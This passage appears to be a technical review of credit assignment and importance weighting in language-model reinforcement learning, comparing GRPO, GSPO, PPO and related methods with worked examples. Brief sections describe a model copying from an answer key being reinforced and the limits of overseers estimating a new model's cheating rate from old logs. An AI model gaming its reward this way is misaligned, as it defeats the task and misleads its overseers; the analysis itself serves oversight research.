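The three middle rows are the most informative because they keep each response's total reward the same and change only its placement. Scores fall as the reward moves toward the end of the response. The last row also suggests that placement matters, since replacing the total while keeping the placement made little difference. The method also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data.

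Moving rewards between tokens without changing the total doesn't change the objective, so with accurate advantages it wouldn't change the expected update either. Early rewards probably help because they leave less for an unreliable critic to predict. The experiment is therefore good evidence that estimating credit is a bottleneck in PPO, at least for chat, though it didn't test long reasoning.

Zhong and colleagues also argue theoretically that token rewards can reduce the number of responses a learner has to try. With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of length H, a learner that sees only whole-response scores may have to try all A^H responses to find the best one. With token rewards, A^(ξ+1) tries are enough, provided that a strong model gives some response a probability of at least A^(−ξ). If A = 2, H = 10 and ξ = 2, that is 8 tries instead of 1,024. But the comparison assumes that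 the learner already has correct token rewards, which a real trainer has to work out from judgments of whole responses.

### A baseline that reduces noise

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes what the trainer subtracts from the reward, but not the reward itself. The method is meant to prevent training collapse, in which a model improves for hundreds of steps until its gradients suddenly become very large and its scores drop.

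Some responses move the parameters more than others, and these contribute most of the noise. Let Wₜ be the sum of the squared sizes of the gradients ∇log π for all tokens up to position t. The baseline at that position is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to responses with a large W:

Bₜ = E[R × Wₜ] / E[Wₜ]

If one response is right and has W = 3, and another is wrong and has W = 1, the plain average score is 0.5 but the weighted baseline is 0.75. The weighted baseline gives credits of +0.25 and −0.75, so the response with the larger gradients gets the credit that is smaller in magnitude. The weighted sum of squared credits, which the method minimizes, is 0.75 with this baseline, compared with 1 with the plain average.

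Computing the true gradient of every token separately would be far too expensive. Li and colleagues estimate its squared size from the token probabilities, which the model computes anyway:

1 − 2π(yₜ | sₜ) + Σᵥ π(v | sₜ)²

where v runs over the vocabulary. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, choosing the likely token adds 0.0002 to W and choosing the unlikely one adds 1.96. An earlier method used the length of the response as a stand-in, but within a group, Li and colleagues found that longer responses could have smaller total gradients.

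They trained Qwen3-8B-Base to solve math problems in a single response, and Qwen2.5-7B to solve them by writing and running code over several turns. These are the best scores each method reached on AIME, a US math competition.

| Method | AIME 2025, single response | AIME 2024, single response | AIME 2025, with code | AIME 2024, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.31 | 31.35 | 18.54 | 27.60 |
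| RLOO | 24.38 | 28.96 | 20.10 | 25.00 |
| Optimal token baseline | 30.31 | 37.29 | 28.13 | 41.46 |

Training did not collapse with the new baseline, even with groups of four responses. These groups did about as well as groups of 32 and used 66% fewer tokens in the single-response setting and 68% fewer with code.

The method cannot show that one token helped more than another, because at any position it subtracts the same number from every response in the group. Li and colleagues' description of it as assigning credit precisely is therefore misleading. The practical version also shifts the expected update a little, because each response's own reward and gradients enter the weighted average. Including them shrinks some credits more than others, and the effect is largest in small groups. The results suggest that noise accounts for much of the apparent credit problem in long responses.

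### Segments, turns and tool use

Two other common units fall between the single token and the whole response. A segment is a stretch of reasoning, such as setting up an equation. A turn is one complete message from the model, which may end in a tool call. In Zhang's survey of 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, work on single responses tends to use tokens, segments or steps, while work on agents tends to use turns.

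Several methods assign credit to individual turns. ArCHer trains a critic to score whole turns and uses each score as the reward for the tokens in that turn. GiGPO finds states that several attempts at a task passed through and compares what happened next in each attempt. This extends GRPO's group comparison to single steps without a critic. CARL updates only at points where the model's uncertainty about its next action was high, and it matched its full-update baseline with 72% fewer gradient updates. Uncertainty is a convenient but imperfect guide to which decisions matter, because a model can also be uncertain about choices that don't affect the outcome.

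Tool-using tasks are harder because they are longer and their actions differ more in consequence. Fixing a bug in a real codebase can take 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Zhang estimates that 100 turns make the signal-to-noise ratio per action about 100 times worse, but correctly notes elsewhere that no multiplier based on length alone holds in general. Choosing the wrong tool can ruin an attempt, while formatting the output badly may do no harm, yet whole-response credit gives both actions the same credit. Agents trained this way sometimes repeated the same safe actions, such as calling one tool over and over.

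The agent also sees only part of its situation, so a search that found nothing may have been the best choice given what it knew. A score at the end can't separate bad judgment from missing information. The trainer can't always go back and try again, because a web page may have changed and restarting a software environment can take minutes. Some methods therefore ask another language model to judge each turn afterward. *CriticSearch* does this for search agents, with a judge that sees the full attempt and the correct answer.

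Zhang's survey also shows when such numbers measure what a step caused. Suppose the trainer can restore the exact state before a step, including the state of the tools. From that state, it runs both the actual step and an alternative, and lets each continue under the same rules. The difference in reward, averaged over many pairs, is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect.

A step's effect depends on the alternative it is compared with. In the running example, the effect of B compared with A is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Compared with whatever the model would normally write, it is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is the advantage. Both numbers are correct, so a claim about a step's credit has to state the comparison.

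Without restoring the state, it may be impossible to tell even whether an action raises or lowers the chance of success. Suppose an unlogged fair coin flip determines which of two buttons an agent presses, and every attempt succeeds. Perhaps button 1 always works and button 0 works only when the coin picks it. Then pressing button 1 raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points. If the buttons' roles are swapped, pressing button 1 lowers it by the same amount. The logs are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the logs can tell them apart. Zhang therefore treats critics and language-model judges as substitutes whose output needs checking against real reruns.

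The experimental evidence behind all these methods is also weaker than the number of papers suggests. Zhang's survey audited 42 papers in full, and only 1 of the 15 on reasoning and 9 of the 27 on agents reported repeated training runs. An improvement of a few points from a single run could easily be luck.

### Credit is about the score

These numbers all estimate how much a piece of text changes the expected final score. None of them measures whether a step is true, whether it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, or whether a person could follow it.

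Suppose the model in the running example has a rare third opening, C, in which it finds the answer key and copies from it, and that this works 99% of the time. The advantage of C is about 0.99 − 0.6 = +0.39, roughly twice that of doing the work. Training with a perfect estimator would therefore reinforce the cheating. Better credit assignment makes this problem worse because it identifies the cheating step with less noise.

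A sentence that explains the plan to the reader but does not affect the answer has an advantage of zero. If most steps hardly affect the outcome, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found, then the score puts little direct pressure on most of the text a monitor reads to be either accurate or misleading.

Math-Shepherd, a method in Zhang's survey that labels reasoning steps automatically, calls a step "correct" if enough continuations from it reach the right answer. This label can be wrong about the step itself, because the model may usually fix a false step later or make a mistake soon after a true one. Checking whether the step is true requires another source of information, such as people who judge each step.

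## Reusing old samples: weights for tokens, prefixes and whole responses

The estimators in the previous section assume that the samples come from the model being trained. In practice, the samples nearly always come from a slightly different model, which makes the learning off-policy. A trainer can correct for this by weighting the samples, with a weight computed from a single token, from the text up to that token (the prefix), or from the whole response. All three weights equal 1 for fresh samples but lead to different updates for old ones.

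### Why the samples are off-policy

One cause is staleness. Long responses are slow to generate, and extra hardware doesn't speed up any single response, because each token depends on the ones before it. Trainers therefore sample a large batch at once, split it into smaller ones, and update the model on each in turn. By the second update, the model is no longer the version that wrote the samples. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* points out that in systems that sample and train at the same time, several versions of the model may even write parts of the same response.

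The other cause is numerical. Trainers usually sample with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Both load the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders, and because computers round after every addition, the token probabilities differ slightly. The sampling program may also store numbers less precisely.

These differences are usually tiny for a single token, but they can be large in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks ("experts"). A rounding error can change which experts the model picks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.9 in the sampling program and 0.001 in the training program. Updates can also change which experts are picked. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group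 Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that about 10% of the experts picked for a given response were different after each update to a 30-billion-parameter model.

The numerical mismatch can also undermine guarantees that an update will improve the model. Han and Hu note that, with single-token weights, the theory guarantees an improvement only over the model as the sampling program runs it. If that version is worse than the one in the training program, an update can satisfy the guarantee and still make the trained model worse.

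### Weighting by inverse probability

The standard correction comes from the evaluation of contextual bandits. Suppose that a log records what an old policy μ wrote and what reward each response earned, and someone wants to know the average reward of a new policy π without running it. The importance ratio of a response is

W(y) = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

The average of W × R over the old responses is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's average reward, provided that the old policy gives some probability to every response the new one could produce. W weights each response by how much more or less likely it is under the new policy than under the old one.

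In the running example, the old model opens with real work (A) or filler (B) equally often. Suppose that a new model opens with A 80% of the time and still answers correctly with probability 0.8 after A and 0.4 after B. Its true average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. Old responses that open with A get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and those that open with B get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average is

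0.5 × 1.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.72

Doubly robust estimation reduces the noise by adding a second model that predicts rewards. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the classical tools for this problem. The estimate is the average predicted reward under the new policy, plus the average of W × (actual reward − predicted reward) over the log. It is unbiased if either the weights or the predictions are right.

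Suppose the predictions are somewhat wrong, at 0.7 after A and 0.5 after B. The predicted average is 0.66 and the correction averages +0.06, so the total is again 0.72. The variance per response falls from 0.54 to 0.23. But the method still multiplies the prediction errors by W, so when the weights vary widely, it helps only if the predictions are good.

Per-decision weighting is another refinement, for processes that give rewards along the way. A reward at step t can't depend on later choices, so its weight needs only the ratios up to step t. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) showed that leaving out the later ratios sometimes increases the variance instead of reducing it. In two of the paper's two-step examples, per-decision weighting lowered the variance from 0.54 to 0.45 in one and raised it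 from 0.12 to 0.24 in the other.

An even simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose every episode gives a reward of 0.5 at the first step. At the second step there are two actions, which the old policy picks equally often. The first has a reward of 0 and a weight of 1.5, and the second has a reward of 1 and a weight of 0.5. Weighting the whole episode gives 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for the first action and 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 for the second, so the estimate is right every time. Per-decision weighting gives 0.5 or 1.0, which is right only on average. Whole-episode weighting puts an unnecessary weight on the first reward, but here the resulting error cancels the error from the second reward. Liu and colleagues prove that per-decision weighting can't do worse if weights and weighted rewards are positively correlated in a certain sense, which they expect when the new policy is close to the best one.

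When a response gets a single score at the end, the two methods are identical, because the only reward comes after the last token and must be multiplied by every token's ratio.

### What a million old responses are worth

These weights look useful to an overseer who wants to estimate how often a new version of a model cheats. Suppose a developer has a million logged responses from the old version, each labeled as cheating or not. The overseer could reweight this log to make the estimate.

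The difficulty is that W is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose that at every token the old model chose between two continuations with equal probability, and the new model chooses them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. Each token's ratio is then 1.1 or 0.9. Its mean is 1, and its second moment (the average of its square) is (1.21 + 0.81)/2 = 1.01. If the ratios are independent, their second moments multiply, as Zhang and colleagues show. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the second moment of W is

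1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000

By a standard rule of thumb, the effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the second moment of W, so a million logged responses are about as useful as 48 fresh ones.

| Response length (tokens) | Second moment of W | Effective size of a million responses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.64 | 608,000 |
| 100 | 2.70 | 370,000 |
| 500 | 145 | 6,900 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 48 |
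| 2,000 | 440 million | 0.002 |

If the new model cheats 5% of the time, a sample of 48 estimates that rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The overseer could get an equally precise estimate by sampling 48 responses from the new model and labeling them.

The estimate is also likely to be too low. The average weight is 1, but the typical weight is 0.007, and fewer than 1,000 of the million responses account for half of the total weight. If the log misses the few heavily weighted cases of cheating, the overseer will get an estimate that is too low and won't be able to tell from the labels. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under their assumptions, the weighted return shrinks toward zero in almost every episode as episodes get longer, even though its average stays correct.

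The calculation assumes that the two versions of the model differ meaningfully at every token. But models often put nearly all the probability on one next token, and two successive versions may give that token almost the same probability. If the second moment per token is 1.0001 instead of 1.01, a 1,000-token response has a second moment of only about 1.1. For a response of 100,000 tokens, which some reasoning models write, it is about 22,000.

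Reweighting works better for questions about the beginning of a response. To estimate how often the new model mentions a shortcut in its first 50 tokens, the overseer needs only the ratios for those 50 tokens, and the million responses in the example still have an effective sample size of about 608,000. This applies the per-decision idea to a label instead of a reward.

### Three weights for the update

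Training runs into the same problem, since the trainer wants the gradient for the new model π but has samples from the old model μ. Let rₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ)/μ(yₜ | sₜ) be the importance ratio of the token at position t. The three candidates are:

- the whole-response ratio, W = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ
- the prefix ratio, Wₜ = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₜ
- the single-token ratio, rₜ

Multiplying the final reward by the whole-response ratio gives the correct gradient on average. This is the correction used in the bandit formulation, and it has the noise just described.

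The prefix ratio also gives the correct gradient on average, but only when it multiplies the token's advantage under the new model. That advantage and ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ) depend only on the text up to position t, so the correction only has to account for the probability of that text. The later ratios average to 1, so including them would only add noise.

The single-token ratio corrects for the choice of token but not for the text before it. It gives the gradient of a surrogate objective that resembles the true one. In this surrogate, the new model samples each token, but the old model generates everything before and after it.

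To see the effect in the running example, suppose the new model opens with A 80% of the time and answers correctly with probability 0.9 after A and 0.7 after B. The samples still come from the old model, which answered correctly with probability 0.8 after A and 0.4 after B. For simplicity, everything after the opening counts as a single second choice. The table shows the expected push toward A at the first choice and how much weight the update gives to improving what follows B.

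| Weight and credit | Push toward A | Weight on what follows B |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples from the new model | 0.032 | 0.2 |
| Whole-response ratio × final reward | 0.032 | 0.2 |
| Prefix ratio × token advantage | 0.032 | 0.2 |
| Prefix ratio × final reward | 0.064 | 0.2 |
| Single-token ratio × final reward | 0.064 | 0.5 |

The single-token ratio is wrong in both columns. It pushes toward A twice as hard as it should, because the openings are scored by how the old model finished them, and the old model was worse at recovering from filler. It also gives too much weight to what follows B, because the old model wrote B more often. The prefix ratio fixes the second error, but fixes the first only if the trainer knows the new model's advantages.

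Zhang and colleagues prove that the prefix ratio is unbiased with token advantages, but in their experiments they give every token of a response the same credit, based on the response's final reward, which the proof doesn't cover. To meet the proof's condition, a trainer would need an accurate critic or fresh continuations from the new model, and the previous section showed that both are hard to get.

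The prefix ratio is less noisy than the whole-response ratio, particularly early in the response. With a second moment of 1.01 per token, its variance is 1.7 at the 100th token, compared with about 21,000 for the whole 1,000-token response. The two ratios are equal at the last token. The update, however, adds up one term per token. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that noise in different terms can cancel or accumulate, so a less noisy ratio at each position doesn't guarantee a less noisy update.

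### When the single-token weight is good enough

GRPO and most related methods use the single-token ratio in spite of its bias. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, explains when this is reasonable. If the two models are close, each ratio can be written as 1 + δₜ, where δₜ is small. Multiplying out the whole-response ratio gives

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) … (1 + δₙ) = 1 + (δ₁ + … + δₙ) + products of two or more δs

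The Qwen team drops the products. The remaining terms have the same gradient as the sum of the single-token ratios, so the token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the sequence-level one.

The products are negligible only if the differences are small over the whole response, not just at each token. If every δ is 0.0001, a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.105, and the approximation gives 1.1. If every δ is 0.001, the ratio is 2.72, but the approximation gives 2.

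The team splits each token's ratio into two factors to show what has to be small:

rₜ = (old model in the training program / old model in the sampling program) × (new model / old model, both in the training program)

The first factor is the numerical mismatch, and the second is staleness. The approximation needs both to be close to 1.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exact error. Each token contributes one term, which is its deviation (rₜ − 1) multiplied by the combined deviation of all later tokens. The error therefore depends on pairs of tokens, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the length.

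The classical error bounds grow in the same way. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two models at any token, meaning the share of probability that the two models place differently. For rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of T tokens, the surrogate's error is at most 2T(T − 1)ε². For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, Li and colleagues calculate a bound of 1,677, which is uninformative because the average reward can't change by more than 1.

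Li and colleagues also derive tighter bounds. One grows with T to the power 1.5 and gives 35 in the same example. Another grows in proportion to T but also depends on the divergence over the whole response. If that divergence is 0.01, the bound is 8.2, or 4.1 with further information about the total variation. They describe their guarantee as the first non-vacuous one for long responses, but in their example even 4.1 is too large to be informative. Bringing the 8.2 below 1 would require the largest divergence at any token to be about 67 times smaller. These are worst-case bounds, and the actual error may be far smaller, but theory doesn't yet explain why training on long responses with single-token weights works as often as it does.

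### Dropping tokens or dropping responses

Most methods also clip, meaning they limit or drop updates whose importance ratio is too far from 1. PPO and GRPO apply clipping to each token separately. They drop a token's update if its credit is positive and its ratio is already above an upper limit, or if its credit is negative and its ratio is already below a lower limit. They keep updates that would bring the new model back toward the old one.

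The rule is meant to stop large changes, but a ratio is a poor measure of how much has changed. Qi and colleagues compare two tokens:

- A rare token goes from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, so the method drops it, although only about 1% of the probability has moved.
- A common token goes from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, just inside a typical lower limit of 0.8, so the method keeps it, although 19% of the probability has moved.

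Token-level clipping therefore mostly removes rare tokens. Qi and colleagues cite earlier findings that these often include tokens a model uses to explore or to begin a new line of reasoning.

Zheng and colleagues proposed group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) to apply both the weight and the clipping to whole responses. They argue that the unit of the update should match the unit of the reward. The whole-response ratio is too unstable to use directly, so GSPO takes its nth root, where n is the number of tokens:

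s = W^(1/n)

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The root keeps s close to 1 for long responses and changes how length affects the update (see the next section). If s is outside its limits, GSPO drops every token of the response. In the experiments, the limits were 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO.

Two correct responses of 1,000 tokens each show how GRPO and GSPO differ. In the first, one token has a ratio of 1.4 and the rest have a ratio of 1. GRPO drops that token and keeps the other 999, while GSPO calculates s = 1.00034 and keeps all 1,000. In the second, every token has a ratio of 1.001. GRPO keeps them all, but GSPO drops them all because s is above 1.0004. The second response has drifted further as a whole, since its full ratio is 2.72 and the first one's is 1.4.

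*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes GSPO's rule because it throws away tokens whose own ratios were fine and can keep a response in which large deviations cancel, such as when one token became ten times more likely and another ten times less likely.

Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO dropped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still improved the model more with the same amount of computation. They conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. The result shows that a method can discard a lot of data and still perform well, but it doesn't show that GSPO's weights are better. GSPO's clipping limits are so narrow that nearly every response it keeps has a weight within a small fraction of a percent of 1. Replacing these weights with 1 would hardly change the update, so GSPO should work about as well without them, as long as the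 clipping stays. Its advantage must come mainly from which responses it drops and from giving every token in a response the same weight. GSPO's weight s also doesn't correct for old samples the way W does. If W is 2.72, GSPO would weight the response by 1.001, while an unbiased estimate requires a weight of 2.72.

The GSPO paper's argument against single-token weights is also weaker than it looks. The paper says they can't do their job because the trainer has only one sample from each next-token distribution, but one sample is enough for an unbiased estimate, and the noise averages out over many responses. The bias in single-token weights comes from the text before and after the token, which they don't correct for. The Qwen team's later paper, which shares several authors with the GSPO paper, defends single-token weights as an approximation.

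Li and colleagues also drop whole responses, but by a stricter test. Their method, Trust Region Masking, compares the two models' full next-token distributions at every position and drops the response if the divergence is above a threshold anywhere, so deviations can't cancel. They argue that dropping only the token that fails isn't enough, because it leaves the two models as far apart as before. However, longer responses are more likely to be dropped. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing the test, the method drops 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token responses. Li and colleagues acknowledge this bias and propose variants that adjust for length.

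Clipping also upsets the cancellation that makes subtracting a baseline harmless, an effect Han and Hu analyze. Suppose the old model chose A and B equally often and the new model chooses A 80% of the time, so the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. The pushes on A are +0.16 from samples of A and −0.16 from samples of B. If the trainer caps ratios at 1.2, the push from samples of A falls to +0.12, and the model moves away from A even if every response earns the same reward.

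Subtracting the group's average reward removes the effect for whole-response ratios, but Han and Hu show that some bias generally remains for single-token ratios. The trainer can remove this bias by also subtracting the average push at each position, computed from the full next-token probabilities.

### How the methods compare in training

The Qwen team tested its account on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. It trained the model on 4,096 math problems and tested it on 90 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. To make the numerical mismatch large, the team used 8-bit numbers for sampling and 16-bit numbers for training. The basic method was REINFORCE with single-token ratios and the group's average reward as the baseline.

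With one update per batch, only the numerical mismatch was left to correct, and the basic method was the most stable and scored best. Without the ratios, training soon collapsed. This is strong evidence that the numerical mismatch matters, at least when it is this large.

With two or more updates per batch, training also needed clipping and Routing Replay, a technique that records which experts processed each token and forces the model to use the same ones during the update. Leaving out either one led to an early collapse. Replaying the experts from the training program's copy of the old model worked better with two updates per batch, while replaying those from the sampling program worked better with four or eight. Both versions have a drawback, since a model with fixed experts isn't quite the model that training is meant to improve. With one update per batch, replay brought no benefit.

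Once training was stable, all of these settings reached similar peak scores. The experiments support the team's two conditions, but they don't compare single-token weights with unbiased ones, because the team considered the whole-response ratio too noisy to use.

Li and colleagues, however, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on math problems and found that token-level clipping made training less stable than single-token weights alone. The results may differ partly because the Qwen team clips according to staleness only, so rounding differences between the two programs can't trigger clipping.

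Trust Region Masking kept training stable in the same experiments, with a threshold of 0.05 for the largest divergence in a response or 0.001 for the average. Looser thresholds of 0.1 for the largest and 0.002 for the average each failed alone but worked when used together. All of these thresholds are at least ten times the divergence of 0.0001 in the theoretical example, so the method's success doesn't depend on the guarantee.

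Two groups tried the prefix ratio. Zhang and colleagues combined it with clipping limits that widen with the square root of the token's position, because the logarithm of the ratio spreads out at about that rate. Fixed limits clipped almost no early tokens but up to 20% of late ones. The models solved competition problems by writing and running code, in responses of up to 8,000 tokens. The table gives average scores on four competitions.

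| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (single-token ratio) | 43.2 | 54.6 |
| GSPO (root of whole-response ratio) | 47.7 | 55.5 |
| Prefix ratio, fixed limits | not tested | 55.7 |
| Prefix ratio, widening limits | 51.4 | 58.8 |

On the larger model, the prefix ratio with fixed limits scored only 0.2 points above GSPO. Nearly all of the gain came from the widening limits.

Cai and colleagues derived the same prefix ratio but found that training with it was highly unstable. Removing samples with extreme ratios didn't prevent a collapse. Their responses could run to 20,000 tokens and they made eight updates per batch, so the ratios could grow larger. They got stable training by taking the tth root of the ratio at position t, as GSPO does for whole responses, and tightening the limits as t increases. But the prefix ratio was justified as an unbiased correction, and taking the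 root makes it biased.

Their method averaged 41.0 on four math competitions with Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 27.7 for GRPO and 35.1 for GSPO. Two methods that use single-token ratios came close. Qi and colleagues' method, which clips according to how much probability has moved, scored 39.0, and another with a redesigned clipping rule scored 40.5. These scores come from each method's best checkpoint, and a gap of half a point could easily be chance. A better clipping rule brought most of the improvement over GRPO, even with single-token ratios.

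## How length averaging, discounting and penalties change what is reinforced

The sequence-level and token-level updates are equal on average only if the trainer sums the token terms, counts the final reward in full at every position, and applies any KL penalty the same way in both updates. Many training programs break one of these conditions in a line or two of code, whether they are described as sequence-level or token-level.

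### Dividing by length

Each token contributes one term to the loss, the number that an update is meant to reduce. GRPO averages these terms over the response instead of adding them, which divides the response's credit by its length. If a wrong answer has a credit of −1, each token gets −0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Right answers have positive credit, so GRPO reinforces each token more in a short right answer than in a long one.

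Lambert compares this with two alternatives. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in all the responses. Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") adds up the terms and divides by a constant, such as the maximum length. The table shows the weight per token when the two wrong answers above are the only responses and the maximum length is 2,000. Only comparisons within a row matter, since adjusting the learning rate can offset differences in overall size between rows.

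| Method | Divisor | 100-token wrong answer | 1,000-token wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the response's own length | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| DAPO | all tokens together | −0.0009 | −0.0009 |
| Dr. GRPO | a constant | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |

In the running example, the average credit is +0.2 after the model opens with real work (A) and −0.2 after it opens with filler (B). Suppose the model then writes either 100 or 1,000 tokens, and the length doesn't affect the answer. If the credit isn't divided by length, it averages the same for both lengths and training favors neither. If it is divided, the average credit after B is −0.002 for the short version and −0.0002 for the long one, so training favors long filler. After A, it is +0.002 for the short version and +0.0002 for the long one, so training favors brief work.

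The two effects cancel if the model picks a length without any sign of how well the response is going. The bias would therefore make failed attempts longer and correct answers shorter, without necessarily making responses longer overall.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off. On five math benchmarks, wrong responses were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. A Llama model with extra math training also produced longer responses under GRPO.

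The shorter wrong answers were measured, but their cause is partly inferred, because Dr. GRPO drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation as well as its length averaging. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the correction makes the gradient noisier.

Two other experiments provide weaker support. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports one of them, in which wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base became much longer than right ones under GRPO's averaging. This gap could also arise because hard problems take more tokens and models get them wrong more often.

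In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained some models only on wrong responses and others only on right ones, then cut the maximum length in testing from 32,768 tokens to 8,192. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by 3.9 points if it had trained on wrong responses and by 1.3 points if it had trained on right ones. This difference is what we would expect from the bias, but Mu and colleagues found that their results held despite the bias, so the bias may not be the cause.

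Token-level methods can have the bias too. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source PPO programs and found that all of them divide by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length and the division is harmless. A sequence-level method avoids the bias if it adds up its terms instead of averaging them. According to Lambert, splitting a batch into parts and adding up their gradients can even flip the balance between short and long responses.

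The divisor may have caused some of the steady growth in response length while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero. Many people took this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" in the output of the base model, before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used such phrases more often, but responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

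### Why GSPO can shorten responses

GSPO weights each response by the nth root of its importance ratio, where n is the number of tokens. The gradient of that root contains a factor of 1/n, so GSPO has the same length bias as GRPO.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that GSPO's clipping makes the length bias worse. In GRPO, they say, right and wrong responses influence the update about equally, so the bias has little effect. GSPO drops whole responses, and its upper clipping limit is often further from 1 than its lower one. It then drops more wrong responses than right ones, so the right ones dominate the update, which favors shorter responses.

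They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, with each method, keeping all other settings the same. Responses grew longer under GRPO and became much shorter under GSPO. Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the 1/n. The table compares LUSPO with GSPO on two text models.

| Model | Method | Average length (tokens) | AIME 2024 score |
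|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6 |

These lengths and scores are good evidence that the divisor matters. We can only infer the role of clipping, because no run changed the clipping alone. LUSPO kept GSPO's clipping rule and its responses did not collapse, so clipping can't be the whole explanation. The training data also matters. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder math problems, responses grew longer under GSPO too.

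Removing the same divisor shortened wrong answers in one study and lengthened responses in the other. An overseer therefore can't interpret a trend in response length without knowing how the program averages and clips.

The root also makes GSPO's correction for old samples depend on length, as *ReSPO* (2026) points out. A short response and a long one with the same average log-ratio per token get the same weight, although the probability of the long response as a whole has changed by a much larger factor.

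### Discounting

With a discount factor γ below 1, the usual token-level code multiplies the final reward by γᵏ for a token k places before the end. With γ = 0.99, a token 500 places before the end gets 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of the credit. In the running example, if 500 tokens follow the opening B, its average credit shrinks from −0.2 to −0.0013. In a long response, the last 69 tokens get half of the total weight, so training would have little effect on a plan at the start of the reasoning.

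Discounting has a different effect at the sequence level. Multiplying the reward for a response of n tokens by γⁿ scales the credit for every token by the same factor. Long correct answers then get little credit, but their early tokens get as much as their late ones.

Both versions favor shorter right answers and leave the reward for a wrong answer unchanged if it is 0. If a wrong answer scores −1, discounting reduces the penalty more the later it comes, which favors longer wrong answers.

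Lambert sees no principled reason to discount when the score applies to the whole response, but thinks discounting may return for agents, because their tool calls are separate decisions with different long-term consequences.

PPO's λ parameter, often set to 0.95, can similarly reduce the credit earlier tokens receive, even without discounting. If the critic's prediction doesn't change until the answer arrives, a token 100 places earlier gets only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of that change.

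Some researchers discount rewards to save tokens. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shortened reasoning this way. It discounts only the reward for correctness, and only over the reasoning tokens, so that the final answer and its formatting don't get worse.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends discounting over a fixed penalty per token, because a fixed penalty could teach a model to stop early instead of solving the problem. It also warns that accuracy may fall if a problem needs more reasoning than the discount allows for. The usual rule of thumb is that a discount factor γ allows for about 1/(1 − γ) tokens, or about 100 tokens when γ is 0.99.

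A reader would therefore notice shorter reasoning, an effect that has been measured. Under token-level discounting, the opening of the reasoning should also stay closer to what the model wrote before training. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and it might not hold, because the same parameters produce every token and training on the ending could also change the opening.

### Where the KL penalty goes

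When a run uses a KL penalty, PPO and RLOO implementations usually subtract it from the reward, while GRPO implementations add it to the loss token by token.

In the reward, the penalty works like any other later consequence of a token. Leaving aside the baseline, the multiplier for token yₜ is

R − β × (log-ratio of yₜ + log-ratios of all later tokens)

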